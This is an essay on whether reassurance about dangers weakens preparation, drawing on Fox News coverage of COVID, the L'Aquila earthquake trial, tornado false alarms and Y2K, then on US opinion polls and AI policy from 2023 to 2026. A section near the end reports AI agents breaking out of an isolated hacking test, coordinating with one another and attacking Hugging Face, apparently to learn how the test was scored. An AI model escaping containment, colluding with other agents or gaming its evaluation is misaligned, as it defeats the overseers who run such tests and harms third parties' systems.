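In early 2020, two hosts on the American channel Fox News spent several weeks giving their audiences opposite accounts of the new coronavirus. This accidentally created something close to an experiment on whether reassuring people about a real danger leads to more deaths, which nobody could ethically run on purpose. Tucker Carlson devoted much of his programme on 28 January to the threat and kept returning to it through February. Sean Hannity, whose programme aired an hour later, hardly mentioned the virus until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March, after President Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was treating it as seriously as Carlson.

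In *Opinions as Facts* (April 2022 version), Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues used this split to estimate how the broadcasts affected viewers' behaviour and the spread of the disease. An earlier draft was called "Misinformation During a Pandemic".

### Separating the broadcasts from the audiences

People choose what they watch, so if the virus hit Hannity's viewers harder, that may be because they were older, poorer or more suspicious of doctors to begin with. Bursztyn and colleagues dealt with this problem in stages.

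They first used a computer analysis of 2019 transcripts to check that the programmes had been alike before the virus appeared. Hannity's was closer to Carlson's than to almost any other evening show on Fox or its liberal rival MSNBC, both in its topics and in how it covered them. The study therefore compared two groups of mostly conservative viewers who had been hearing much the same things.

In a survey on 3 April 2020, 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or over reported when they had first changed any habits because of the coronavirus, for example by washing their hands more or cancelling a trip. Hannity's viewers had changed about four and a half days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's a little over three days earlier. Only 16 per cent of all respondents had changed anything before 1 March. Hannity's viewers were 11 percentage points less likely to have done so than viewers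 of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's were 12 points more likely. But respondents gave these dates from memory, and people who were already cautious may have preferred Carlson.

The researchers then used official counts of cases and deaths in 3,100 counties to compare places where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson with places where he was less popular. They adjusted for Fox's overall popularity, the number of televisions switched on at each hour of the evening, and local differences in age, income, health and politics.

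Viewers in a county might still prefer Hannity for some unmeasured reason that also helped the virus to spread. To address this, Bursztyn and colleagues used differences in when people watch television, which affect how much of Hannity they see whatever they think of him. If Fox is equally popular in two towns, but people tend to switch on during Hannity's hour in one and Carlson's in the other, Fox viewers in the first town will see more of Hannity. For each area, the researchers multiplied the share of televisions on during Hannity's hour, leaving out his own viewers, by Fox's share of the audience when neither host was on air. They used the result to predict how far the area leaned towards Hannity, and compared this predicted leaning with cases and deaths.

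The method works only if the combination of viewing hours and Fox's popularity affected the disease through these programmes alone. Nobody can prove that, but the combination was not clearly related to a county's Republican vote, its residents' belief in human-caused climate change, or the other traits the researchers checked.

The table shows the estimated difference for a county that leaned one standard deviation further towards Hannity, roughly the gap between an average county and one that leaned further than five-sixths of the rest. "Borderline" results narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance.

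| Date in 2020 | Cases, direct comparison | Cases, using viewing hours | Deaths, direct comparison | Deaths, using viewing hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | +5% | +36% | +0.4% (within chance) | +2% (within chance) |
| 28 March | +10% | +23% (within chance) | +4% | +26% |
| 11 April | +8% (borderline) | +10% (within chance) | +9% | +33% (borderline) |

The timing also suggests that the broadcasts caused the difference. The hosts' coverage differed most in mid-February. Their viewers' precautions differed most about two weeks later, cases about two weeks after that, and deaths after another two weeks. When the hosts began to agree, the gap in cases shrank. A lasting difference between the audiences, such as worse health in one of them, would not explain why the gap grew and then shrank.

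This is strong evidence that what a trusted speaker says about a danger can change how many people die of it. The size of the effect is much less certain. For deaths on 28 March, the estimate based on viewing hours is six times the direct one. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that imprecise audience figures may explain part of the gap, and that viewing hours had more influence in counties with older residents. The percentages are also hard to convert into numbers of deaths, because most counties had recorded none by that date and the researchers added one to every count to make the calculation possible. They report that the zero counts do not explain the result.

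The county figures also compare Hannity with Carlson, so they can't separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of warning. In the survey, the two hosts' viewers differed from other Fox viewers by similar amounts in opposite directions, which suggests that both mattered. For much of February, many politicians and news outlets, and even the government scientist Anthony Fauci, were also optimistic, suggesting that the virus would probably be contained.

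### L'Aquila, 2009

Tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila since October 2008, with more than 100 nearby in March 2009 alone. A laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani was alarming residents with forecasts based on radon gas, a method seismologists do not accept. On 30 March, a magnitude 4.1 shock struck hours after regional officials had announced that they foresaw no more. Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called the country's leading experts to a meeting in the city on 31 March. Imperiale and Vanclay (2018), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, quote a phone call in which Bertolaso described the meeting as a media move, held "because we want to reassure and calm people".

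*At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) describes a television interview that Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, gave before the experts met. He said that the situation was "certainly normal" and posed "no danger", and that scientists had assured him the tremors were favourable because they released energy. When the journalist suggested a nice glass of wine, he agreed and recommended the local Montepulciano.

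Two of the experts later told prosecutors that they strongly disagreed with the claim about energy. In the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi called a great earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule it out. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* notes that the next morning at least two television stations and a newspaper nevertheless presented the interview as an announcement by the scientists.

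At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, told Hall that his father used to take the family outside after any tremor at night. When a shock came shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, Vittorini discussed with his wife and daughter whether to go out, remembered the officials' assurances, and persuaded them to stay. Their building collapsed in the earthquake, killing his wife and daughter. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* reports that prosecutors argued that reassurance had influenced at least 29 residents' decisions to stay inside.

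In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013) reports that Billi faulted them for a "media operation" that kept people indoors. It also reports that he agreed nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although many commentators took the verdict as punishment for failing to predict it. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's supreme court upheld both decisions in 2015.

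Civil courts later had to decide what the reassurance had caused. In one case, the judge held that De Bernardinis's statements could have influenced residents, but required evidence that they had influenced the people in each claim (L'Unione Sarda, *L'Aquila earthquake, government sentenced to compensate the victims' families*). In another, the judge cut damages by 30 per cent because victims had stayed in bed despite two tremors that night (L'Unione Sarda, *Earthquake in L'Aquila, the shock sentence*). A lawyer whose daughter had died called that ruling absurd and said, "My daughter was reassured, just like everyone else" (The Local, *Anger in Italy as judge blames L'Aquila quake victims for own deaths*, 2022).

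### Why the testimony proves less

Documents from before the earthquake show what officials said and why. The claim that their words kept people indoors rests mainly on what survivors and relatives said afterwards, and there is no comparison group. After months of tremors without a major earthquake, many families might have stayed in bed even without reassurance. Grief can change how people remember a decision, and claimants had money at stake. Residents who heard the interview and slept outside anyway had little reason to come forward.

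Vittorini's account contains a rough before-and-after comparison. When the shock of 30 March struck, he told his wife and son by phone to leave the house at once, but on 5 April he kept the family inside. The first shock was stronger, though, and came in the afternoon, when going outdoors is easier. By contrast, Bursztyn and colleagues had data on thousands of counties, on deaths that officials recorded without regard to what people watched, and on differences in viewing that were not caused by opinions about the virus. The evidence from L'Aquila makes it plausible that reassurance led to some deaths, but we can't estimate the number from it.

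Boschi instead told Scientific American, in *Italian Seismologists on Trial for Manslaughter for Bad Quake Prediction*, that poor building standards were mostly to blame. A 1999 survey had found more than 550 masonry buildings in the city at medium to high risk of collapse in a major earthquake. Imperiale and Vanclay add that experts had known about the weak buildings for at least twenty years, and that the city had no civil protection plans. This neglect began long before the week of reassurance, so the reassurance can't have caused it. The neglect may have encouraged the reassurance, because officials who had prepared so little had few other ways to respond to public alarm.

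### What false alarms cost

Officials in L'Aquila did face a hard decision about when to warn the public. The engineer Giuseppe Grandori and his colleagues had studied similar tremors in three other parts of Italy and found that a major earthquake followed a medium-sized shock within several days about 2 per cent of the time. An official who raised the alarm after every such shock would be wrong about 49 times in 50. Boschi said that if seismologists alerted people every time, prosecutors would probably charge them with causing unjustified alarm.

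Any one resident's risk of dying was much smaller than 2 per cent. The earthquake killed 309 people and displaced about 65,000. If the number displaced is a rough guide to the number exposed, the earthquake killed about one in 200 of those exposed. Multiplying that by 2 per cent gives a chance of death of about 1 in 10,000 after each medium-sized shock, and more for people in weak buildings. Evacuating a whole city for several days at those odds would be hard to justify. Spending a night in the car is much less disruptive, and a family in a cracked building might well think it worthwhile. Officials could have given an efficacy message by telling residents the true odds and which buildings to leave.

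Repeated warnings may also become less effective. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can test whether people stop listening. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 onwards in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates, and found that tornadoes were more likely to kill people where false alarms had recently been more common. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but the false alarms were not randomly assigned. Regions also differ in other ways, such as their housing and how many tornadoes strike at night, so the result depends on how well the analysis accounted for these differences.

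Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find the same effect in people's own reports. They ran four surveys of 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States in total. A county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents had little idea what the rate was. Those who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take shelter. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding, since people can hardly lose trust in warnings because of a rate they haven't noticed. Perhaps false alarms affect people in ways they don't report, or places with more false alarms are more dangerous for some other reason.

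Forecasters who reduce false alarms will miss more real events unless they also become more skilful. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, tornado forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years, but they now required stronger evidence before issuing a warning. As a result, they gave fewer false alarms but were more likely to miss tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit because he believes false alarms lead to deaths.

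### When nothing happens after a warning

A warning can also look false because people acted on it, as in Merton's "suicidal prophecy". This is called the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year-2000 problem (Y2K).

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Predictions of what would follow ranged from economic damage to the end of civilisation. Governments and companies spent $200 billion to $500 billion on repairs, according to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?* Almost nothing went wrong. In the first hours of 2000, the most serious failure reported from Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. In his blog post *Y2K*, the Australian economist John Quiggin recalls that everyone claimed victory.

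Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. His best evidence comes from places that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only its critical systems, yet it had no serious failures. Small businesses and schools that had made no repairs also avoided serious failures. Many organisations had also begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any critical system failing. Quiggin thinks most organisations could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared.

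In defence of the repairs, The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* answers the point about Italy by noting that corrected software went all over the world, so people who did not prepare benefited from the work of those who did. It adds that code reviews and exercises had found many real faults. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that developing countries relied less on computers and were more used to coping with breakdowns.

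Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that if relying on other countries' work was safe, Australia should have done the same. The second point holds for any one country but not for all of them at once, because somebody had to write the corrected software. His argument is stronger against the costly inspection of lifts, vehicles and other equipment with built-in chips. Software written elsewhere could not have protected devices that nobody had updated, and those devices kept working. Repairs to large financial and administrative systems probably prevented real trouble, while much of the device-by-device checking probably achieved little. Neither the American nor the Australian government published a proper comparison of costs and benefits, which might have settled the question.

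The dispute shows that warnings can be tested despite the paradox, at least when some people ignore them. It also shows how blame affects officials' choices. Quiggin notes that an adviser who recommended waiting would get little credit for saving money but a lot of blame if systems failed, while one who recommended full repairs could always say the repairs had worked. In L'Aquila, officials seem to have been more afraid of blame for causing alarm.

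### The fear of panic

Officials often justify reassurance by saying that frightened people will panic. At the L'Aquila meeting, one expert said unfounded rumours were creating panic, and a regional official replied that the police had identified the people responsible. Giuliani says the authorities accused him of causing public alarm and forbade him to make statements.

Disaster sociologists, including Enrico Quarantelli, have found that people in danger seldom panic in the sense of fleeing blindly with no thought for others. More often they look for relatives, check what their neighbours are doing and take too long to leave. Quarantelli thought panic was most likely when people believed their only way out was closing.

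The frightened residents of L'Aquila were taking precautions. Vittorini's father took his family to a piazza and waited for morning. Some residents pointed out cracks at meetings about their apartment buildings, and asked for inspections and civil protection plans. Officials who saw these actions as alarm that needed calming were discouraging preparation. Similarly, when governments announced in late 1999 that they had largely solved the Y2K problem, a minority of people didn't believe them and stored water and canned food, which was unnecessary but hardly panic.

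Merton's bank run differs from an earthquake because frightened depositors cause the bank's failure by withdrawing their money. Calming people makes sense when their fear would cause the harm, provided that what they hear is true.

### A date, a precaution and a trusted speaker

People had to act on all of these dangers soon or by a known date. The Y2K problem was due at midnight on a known day, a tornado arrives within minutes of a warning, and the epidemic and the tremors called for decisions within weeks or days. People also knew what to do, whether that meant washing their hands, taking shelter, sleeping outside or repairing a program. Where reassurance seems to have done harm, the audience trusted the speaker. In another part of their research, Bursztyn and colleagues offered Fox viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a recent statistic and let them choose a television clip to help.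 Three-quarters chose an opinion programme over a news programme, and raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference. De Bernardinis was speaking for the state and claimed the support of scientists.

AI resembles these earlier cases most closely in the trust people place in whoever reassures them. Some listeners may trust the head of an AI company the way Hannity's viewers trusted Hannity, and a minister can repeat the executive's assurances as if they were the view of scientists.

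The best evidence from these cases, like that from the psychological experiments, is about what individuals do to protect themselves. It applies only indirectly to loss of control over an AI system, because individuals have no precaution against that comparable to spending a night in the car.

Forecasts of when AI might cause a catastrophe, if it ever does, also differ by decades. Reassurance about AI is therefore more likely to make a government postpone a precaution for another year than to make someone skip one on a particular night, and researchers will find its effects much harder to trace. This is closer to L'Aquila's long delay in strengthening its weak buildings than to what happened there in the week before the earthquake. Experts had described the danger for twenty years without being able to say when an earthquake would strike, and the city had put off the work long before De Bernardinis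 went on television.

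## Messages, public opinion and policy on AI from 2023 to 2026

Public concern about AI and demand for AI laws did not fall in the United States between 2023 and 2026, while politicians and company leaders were promising good results. This is evidence against the idea that reassurance makes the public much less watchful, though not against a small effect. It is much weaker evidence about the effect on officials, who decide how far a country prepares.

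### What the public heard

In February 2026, President Trump offered almost pure reassurance about jobs, asking listeners only to be smart. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) quotes an NBC interview in which he listed earlier scares about the internet and robots and concluded, "And you end up, if you're smart, doing great."

The AI industry also paid for political campaigns. CafeF's *Không phải Sam Altman, đây mới là 1 nhân vật* (2026), an article on a Vietnamese business site, describes a coalition of super PACs (American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that the industry set up to support friendly candidates and win over the public. Technology magnates, including OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, promised more than $100 million to one of them, Leading the Future, which began work in the summer of 2025.

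In April 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, who helped to found Leading the Future, complained that people were hearing too much alarming talk about AI. He said that some of the discussion was irresponsible and that such ideas have consequences. Days earlier, someone had thrown a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. *OpenAI po ataku na Altmana* (Spider's Web, 2026) reports that the 20-year-old man accused of attempted murder had voiced strong fears about AI and had links to PauseAI, a group that opposes further AI development but says it acts only peacefully. PauseAI disowned the attack, and the man's family said he had mental health problems. One attack by a man who was reportedly ill can't show how warnings about AI affect people in general.

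Lehane's own message was partly reassuring. TechRadar's *'This is not fun and games…'* quotes him as saying that the industry must explain why AI is "going to be really good" for people and their families, though he also mocked the idea that everyone will soon be painting watercolours in a beach house. CafeF reports that he thinks a company that admits to a problem owes the public a practical solution, and that OpenAI had proposed several, including a four-day working week. These proposals are nearer to an efficacy message.

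Altman made a similar complaint after OpenAI paused development of a model because of a security incident. The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that he criticised AI developers for talking for years about extinction and lost jobs without properly explaining the benefits or how to reduce the harms. He wanted the industry to promise people more power and personal freedom. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has also criticised "doomer" messages.

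If these three men are right that warnings drowned out the good news, high public concern doesn't show that reassurance has little effect, because people may have heard too little of it. Nobody seems to have counted the messages, but Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports what people remembered hearing. In early October 2026, 83 per cent of Americans were hearing news about AI, and a third said it was an equal mix of positive and negative. Among people who actively follow the news, 71 per cent were hearing negative stories, compared with 60 per cent of those who don't. So optimistic messages were common, but people heard them alongside negative ones.

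By 2026 the warnings had become more specific. In July, AI company employees called for slower AI progress in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Because the essay named who should do what, it was an efficacy message as well as a warning.

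Trump rejected the calls to slow down and promised never to "stifle" AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* notes that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that he also feared losing ground to China. Only the hoax claim is reassurance in the critic's sense. In the rule for deciding when to prepare, believing it lowers one's estimate of *p*, the chance of harm, while the worry about China raises *c*, the cost of the precaution.

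Some commentators objected to the whole conversation. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) considered anxiety about AI rational but objected to the tone of ten days of public discussion in September, calling the discussion "absurd and irresponsible".

Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons. Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, thought chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and characters instead of regulation. If Aronoff is right, cheerful and frightened interviews could both delay a law by taking up time people might have spent discussing it.

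### Polls that asked the same question again

Most polls on AI can't show a trend, because each pollster asks different questions. In March 2026, NBC News (2026) published a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 26 per cent felt positive about AI, 27 per cent were neutral and 46 per cent felt negative. Fifty-seven per cent said the risks outweighed the benefits, and 34 per cent said the opposite. The pollsters listed no earlier answers to either question, so these widely quoted figures don't show whether opinion had changed.

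In September, NBC News (2026) reported that 70 per cent of more than 7,000 adults were more worried than excited about AI. This doesn't show that worry had risen from the 46 per cent in March, because the questions were different. Polls on the pace of AI are also hard to compare. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59 per cent of voters told Fox News in January that AI was moving too fast. The figure was 71 per cent in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 per cent in the September poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe. Three pollsters with different samples and wording could produce that rise and fall even if nobody's opinion had changed.

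Poll questions are more informative when they are repeated. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks whether it does more harm than good in their own daily lives. Quinnipiac repeated its question in September 2026 for *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In December 2025, Fox News found that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier.

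| Pollster and answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried | | 56% | | 63% | |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | | | | 44% | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| Quinnipiac: government not doing enough to regulate AI | | | | 69% | 74% (March) |

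In Pew's series, concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and then hardly changed for three years. The jump came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when millions of people first used a language model and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a joint statement on the risk of extinction. We can't tell from the polls which mattered more. Gallup's figures fell and then rose again, so concern did not climb throughout. It is better described as high and roughly stable up to 2025, with signs of a rise afterwards.

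Part of the rise in pessimism about AI in Quinnipiac's polls came from people making up their minds. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good grew by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell by 4 and the share with no opinion fell by 7.

Opinion about jobs is a clearer test, because Trump's reassurance in February 2026 was about jobs. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Pew's figure rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in June 2026, and Gallup's from 73 to 79 per cent in a year. The three questions cover different periods, but pessimism about jobs increased on all of them, contrary to the reassurance.

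### What the trend can rule out

Given these trends, optimistic messages probably did not have a large effect on the public as a whole, but a small effect could easily have gone unnoticed. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, one optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points. Pew's latest poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a change between two polls of that size must be at least about 2.5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. An effect as large as the speech's would be barely detectable, and a single alarming news story could cancel it.

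We also don't know how concerned the public would have been without the optimistic messages. AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and people might have become much more worried if nobody had reassured them. Familiarity with AI might also have kept concern steady. Steady concern could mean that nothing influenced it or that several strong influences offset one another.

According to Spider's Web, Lehane says research shows that people become more hopeful about AI the more they use it. The British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, in which people who used an AI system became more positive about it, gives this claim some support. But use and worry have increased together in the United States. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share using AI to research topics rose from 37 to 51 per cent over eleven months, while the share expecting harm rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Gallup found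 that Americans had become both more familiar with AI and more negative about it since 2024. Using AI may still make each person a little more hopeful, but if so, other influences outweighed this effect.

The executives delivering these messages were also little trusted and not widely known. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator Research found that 65 per cent didn't know who Altman was, and 83 per cent didn't know Amodei. Hannity's viewers, by contrast, regularly chose to watch him. Reassurance from an unfamiliar executive who sells the product is therefore a much weaker test of the critic's claim. Amodei's low profile also limits how many people his warnings can have reached directly.

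CafeF mentions two further signs that optimistic messages about AI were poorly received. Graduation audiences booed speakers who spoke optimistically about AI, and some candidates cited opposition from the industry's super PACs to show voters that they were independent. If people resent reassurance, it may even make them more watchful.

### Republicans and a president they trust

Trump is much better known than Altman, and many Republicans trust him. If the effect of reassurance depends on who gives it, Trump's should have worked on Republicans.

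Republicans have become less worried about AI relative to Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but that the two were level by the summer of 2025, at 50 and 51 per cent. In NBC's March 2026 poll, according to Newsmax, 33 per cent of Republicans were positive about AI and 33 per cent were negative, compared with 20 per cent and 56 per cent of Democrats. By late September, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, Ortutay and Sanders report.

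We would expect this if Republicans were taking their lead from the president, but also if Democrats had turned against a technology they associated with Trump and the executives around him. Republicans did not follow Trump in everything. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent in a year, the largest fall of any political group.

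The most suggestive change in public opinion came in the autumn of 2026. In Navigator Research's September poll, 42 per cent of Americans had a favourable view of AI and 51 per cent an unfavourable one. In its poll of 1 to 5 October, the figures were 46 and 45 per cent. Among Republicans, net favourability rose from −1 to +15. Between the two polls, on 29 September, Trump brought the heads of the leading AI companies to Washington, argued that their industry should "self-regulate", and announced a safety accord.

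The timing fits a reassuring effect on people who trust the speaker, but the polls don't establish one. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, 400 of them Republicans, sampling error alone could move the Republican gap by about 13 points and the overall gap by about 8. The changes were 16 and 10, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation for either. Republicans had also stood at +17 in December 2025, so they may have been returning to their usual view after a frightening September, and would perhaps have done so without the summit. In addition, 59 per cent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the order Trump signed at the time renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

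In Navigator's October poll, 52 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 33 per cent approved. Ortutay and Sanders put disapproval at 67 per cent a week earlier, in a poll that may have given people fewer ways to avoid answering. A president can calm his supporters while alarming everyone else, and a national average would hide both effects.

### Strong demand, few laws

Public demand for AI precautions is high in the United States, whereas the critic argues that reassurance weakens preparation by keeping demand low. Quinnipiac found in September 2026 that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. When it offered four options for the pace of AI, 30 per cent chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm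 humans?* (2026) also found that people wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

The federal government's main response that month was a voluntary White House accord signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors. The Pulse of NH reported that Trump called it a "constitution" and that lawmakers were still considering what to do, if anything. The accord has some value as preparation if the companies keep to it, but no court can enforce it, and a company that breaks it faces embarrassment rather than a penalty.

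States have gone further. Illinois has enacted SB 315, and New York has enacted the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed the act in December 2025, so the events of the following summer can't have caused it. It takes effect in January 2027. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. Britain set up a public body in 2023 to test AI systems but has passed no comparable law.

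These differences don't show which places had heard more reassurance, because the EU has regulated many products more strictly than the United States since long before anyone gave speeches about AI. A count of laws also omits whether any government has rehearsed its emergency response, and rehearsal matters most in the first days after an accident.

Strong demand in the United States produced little federal law, partly because AI was not the issue people voted on. In March, NBC asked voters to name the most important issue facing the country and offered nine choices, from inflation to abortion, that did not include AI. Voters could name another issue, but only 1 per cent did. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in some races by the autumn, but people who vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills do not necessarily want tests of dangerous models.

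Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to turn to. In the same NBC poll, 33 per cent said neither party would do a good job on AI, compared with 12 per cent for the economy. RealClearPolling reports growing doubt since 2023 that the federal government can regulate AI properly. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." In the rule's terms, people like Theusch have a high *p* and a low *q*. They need an efficacy message, and hearing less optimism would not help them.

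### Whether officials were reassured

Reassurance could still have weakened preparation by influencing the few people who write and sign laws. Whatever the poll results, Washington might have officials like von Wendt's minister, who adopts a researcher's optimism without her doubts. CafeF gives some evidence that companies see it this way. Lehane told an interviewer that he saw persuading the world to welcome OpenAI as the same challenge as persuading legislators to adopt rules that don't restrict its growth.

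But legislators can be influenced without being reassured. A congressman who expects a super PAC to spend millions against him may drop a safety bill while remaining as worried as before. Another may think AI is dangerous but believe that China would gain from American caution. A third may have always opposed regulation and welcome an expert who says the danger is small, because that gives him a reason to offer his constituents. The critic's account fits only a legislator who would have supported the bill but changed his mind because he came to think the danger was smaller.

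The third case may be the most common, and it is easy to mistake for the fourth. When a politician repeats an executive's reassurance and then votes against a law, the reassurance seems to have caused the vote. If he had already decided, the reassurance still made his vote easier to defend, but the law might have failed anyway. Trump's words are hard to interpret for the same reason. He called the warnings a hoax and also cited China, and nobody outside his circle knows which, if either, led him to prefer self-regulation.

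Evidence of what officials believed before and after a meeting would have to come from their own records, such as briefing papers, emails and drafts, rather than from opinion polls. Investigators had that kind of evidence in L'Aquila, where a recorded phone call showed why Bertolaso had called the experts together.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The record is hard to interpret mainly because a real incident changed messages and policy at the same time. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of the company's test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. They were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents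 were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI then paused some of its training, Amodei called for a slower pace, and Trump brought the companies to the White House. Any of these events, or the attack itself, could have affected public opinion. Quinnipiac described its September poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and found 73 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. It gave no earlier figure for that question, so we can't tell whether the attack, the warnings or neither had raised concern.

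Quinnipiac found almost no change where it had an earlier figure for comparison. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55 per cent in March, before the attack, and 53 per cent in September, after the attack and the calls to slow down. This is surprising if events or messages affect opinion much. Perhaps people don't think of runaway agents when asked about their daily lives. The attack may also have made some people more worried while Trump's dismissal of it made others less so.

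The summer's alarm does not seem to have pushed other dangers out of people's minds, which Lennard had feared it would. In the October poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent of AI eliminating many jobs, and 33 per cent of human extinction. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Both results agree with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, although neither poll measured the same worries before July.

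The White House accord adds a further difficulty because it was both a public message and a safety measure. Some Republicans who felt better about AI in October may have believed Trump's claim that the warnings were a hoax, in which case a message reduced their concern without reducing the danger. Others may have heard that six companies had agreed to outside audits and reasonably concluded that AI had become a little safer. In that case, preparation reduced their concern, which is the reverse of what the critic describes.

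To tell these apart, a pollster would have needed to question the same people before and after the summit and ask what they had heard about it. The pollster would also have needed to ask separately how likely they thought harm was and how well they thought the companies' promises would work. Even then, people who follow Trump's speeches differ in other ways from people who don't. Bursztyn and colleagues avoided that problem because some counties happened to see more of one host than the other. News of the attack, the essay and the accord reached the whole United States within weeks, so no group of Americans had heard the reassurance but not the alarm.

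## Self-fulfilling forecasts among the people who build and govern AI

Company leaders, investors and senior officials hear many of the same forecasts as voters, but their reactions can change within months how AI turns out. If the few people who run the leading companies all expect a race, they will probably have one. In the 1950s, economists worked out how a forecast can be accurate even though people react to it. Their method helps show which forecasts about AI are likely to be self-fulfilling and which self-defeating.

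### When a published forecast can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts were bound to fail, because any forecast with enough authority would change the behaviour it predicted. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that an accurate public forecast was possible in principle. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about election forecasts, which may draw some voters to the predicted winner and others to the predicted loser. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a compact version of the argument.

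Let *f* be the published forecast and *R*(*f*) the outcome once people have reacted to it, with both between 0 and 100 per cent. The forecast is accurate only if *f* = *R*(*f*). At least one accurate forecast exists if the outcome never jumps as the forecast changes. On a square graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, *R* is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge. That line must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where forecast and outcome are equal, and the forecast at that point will come true after publication.

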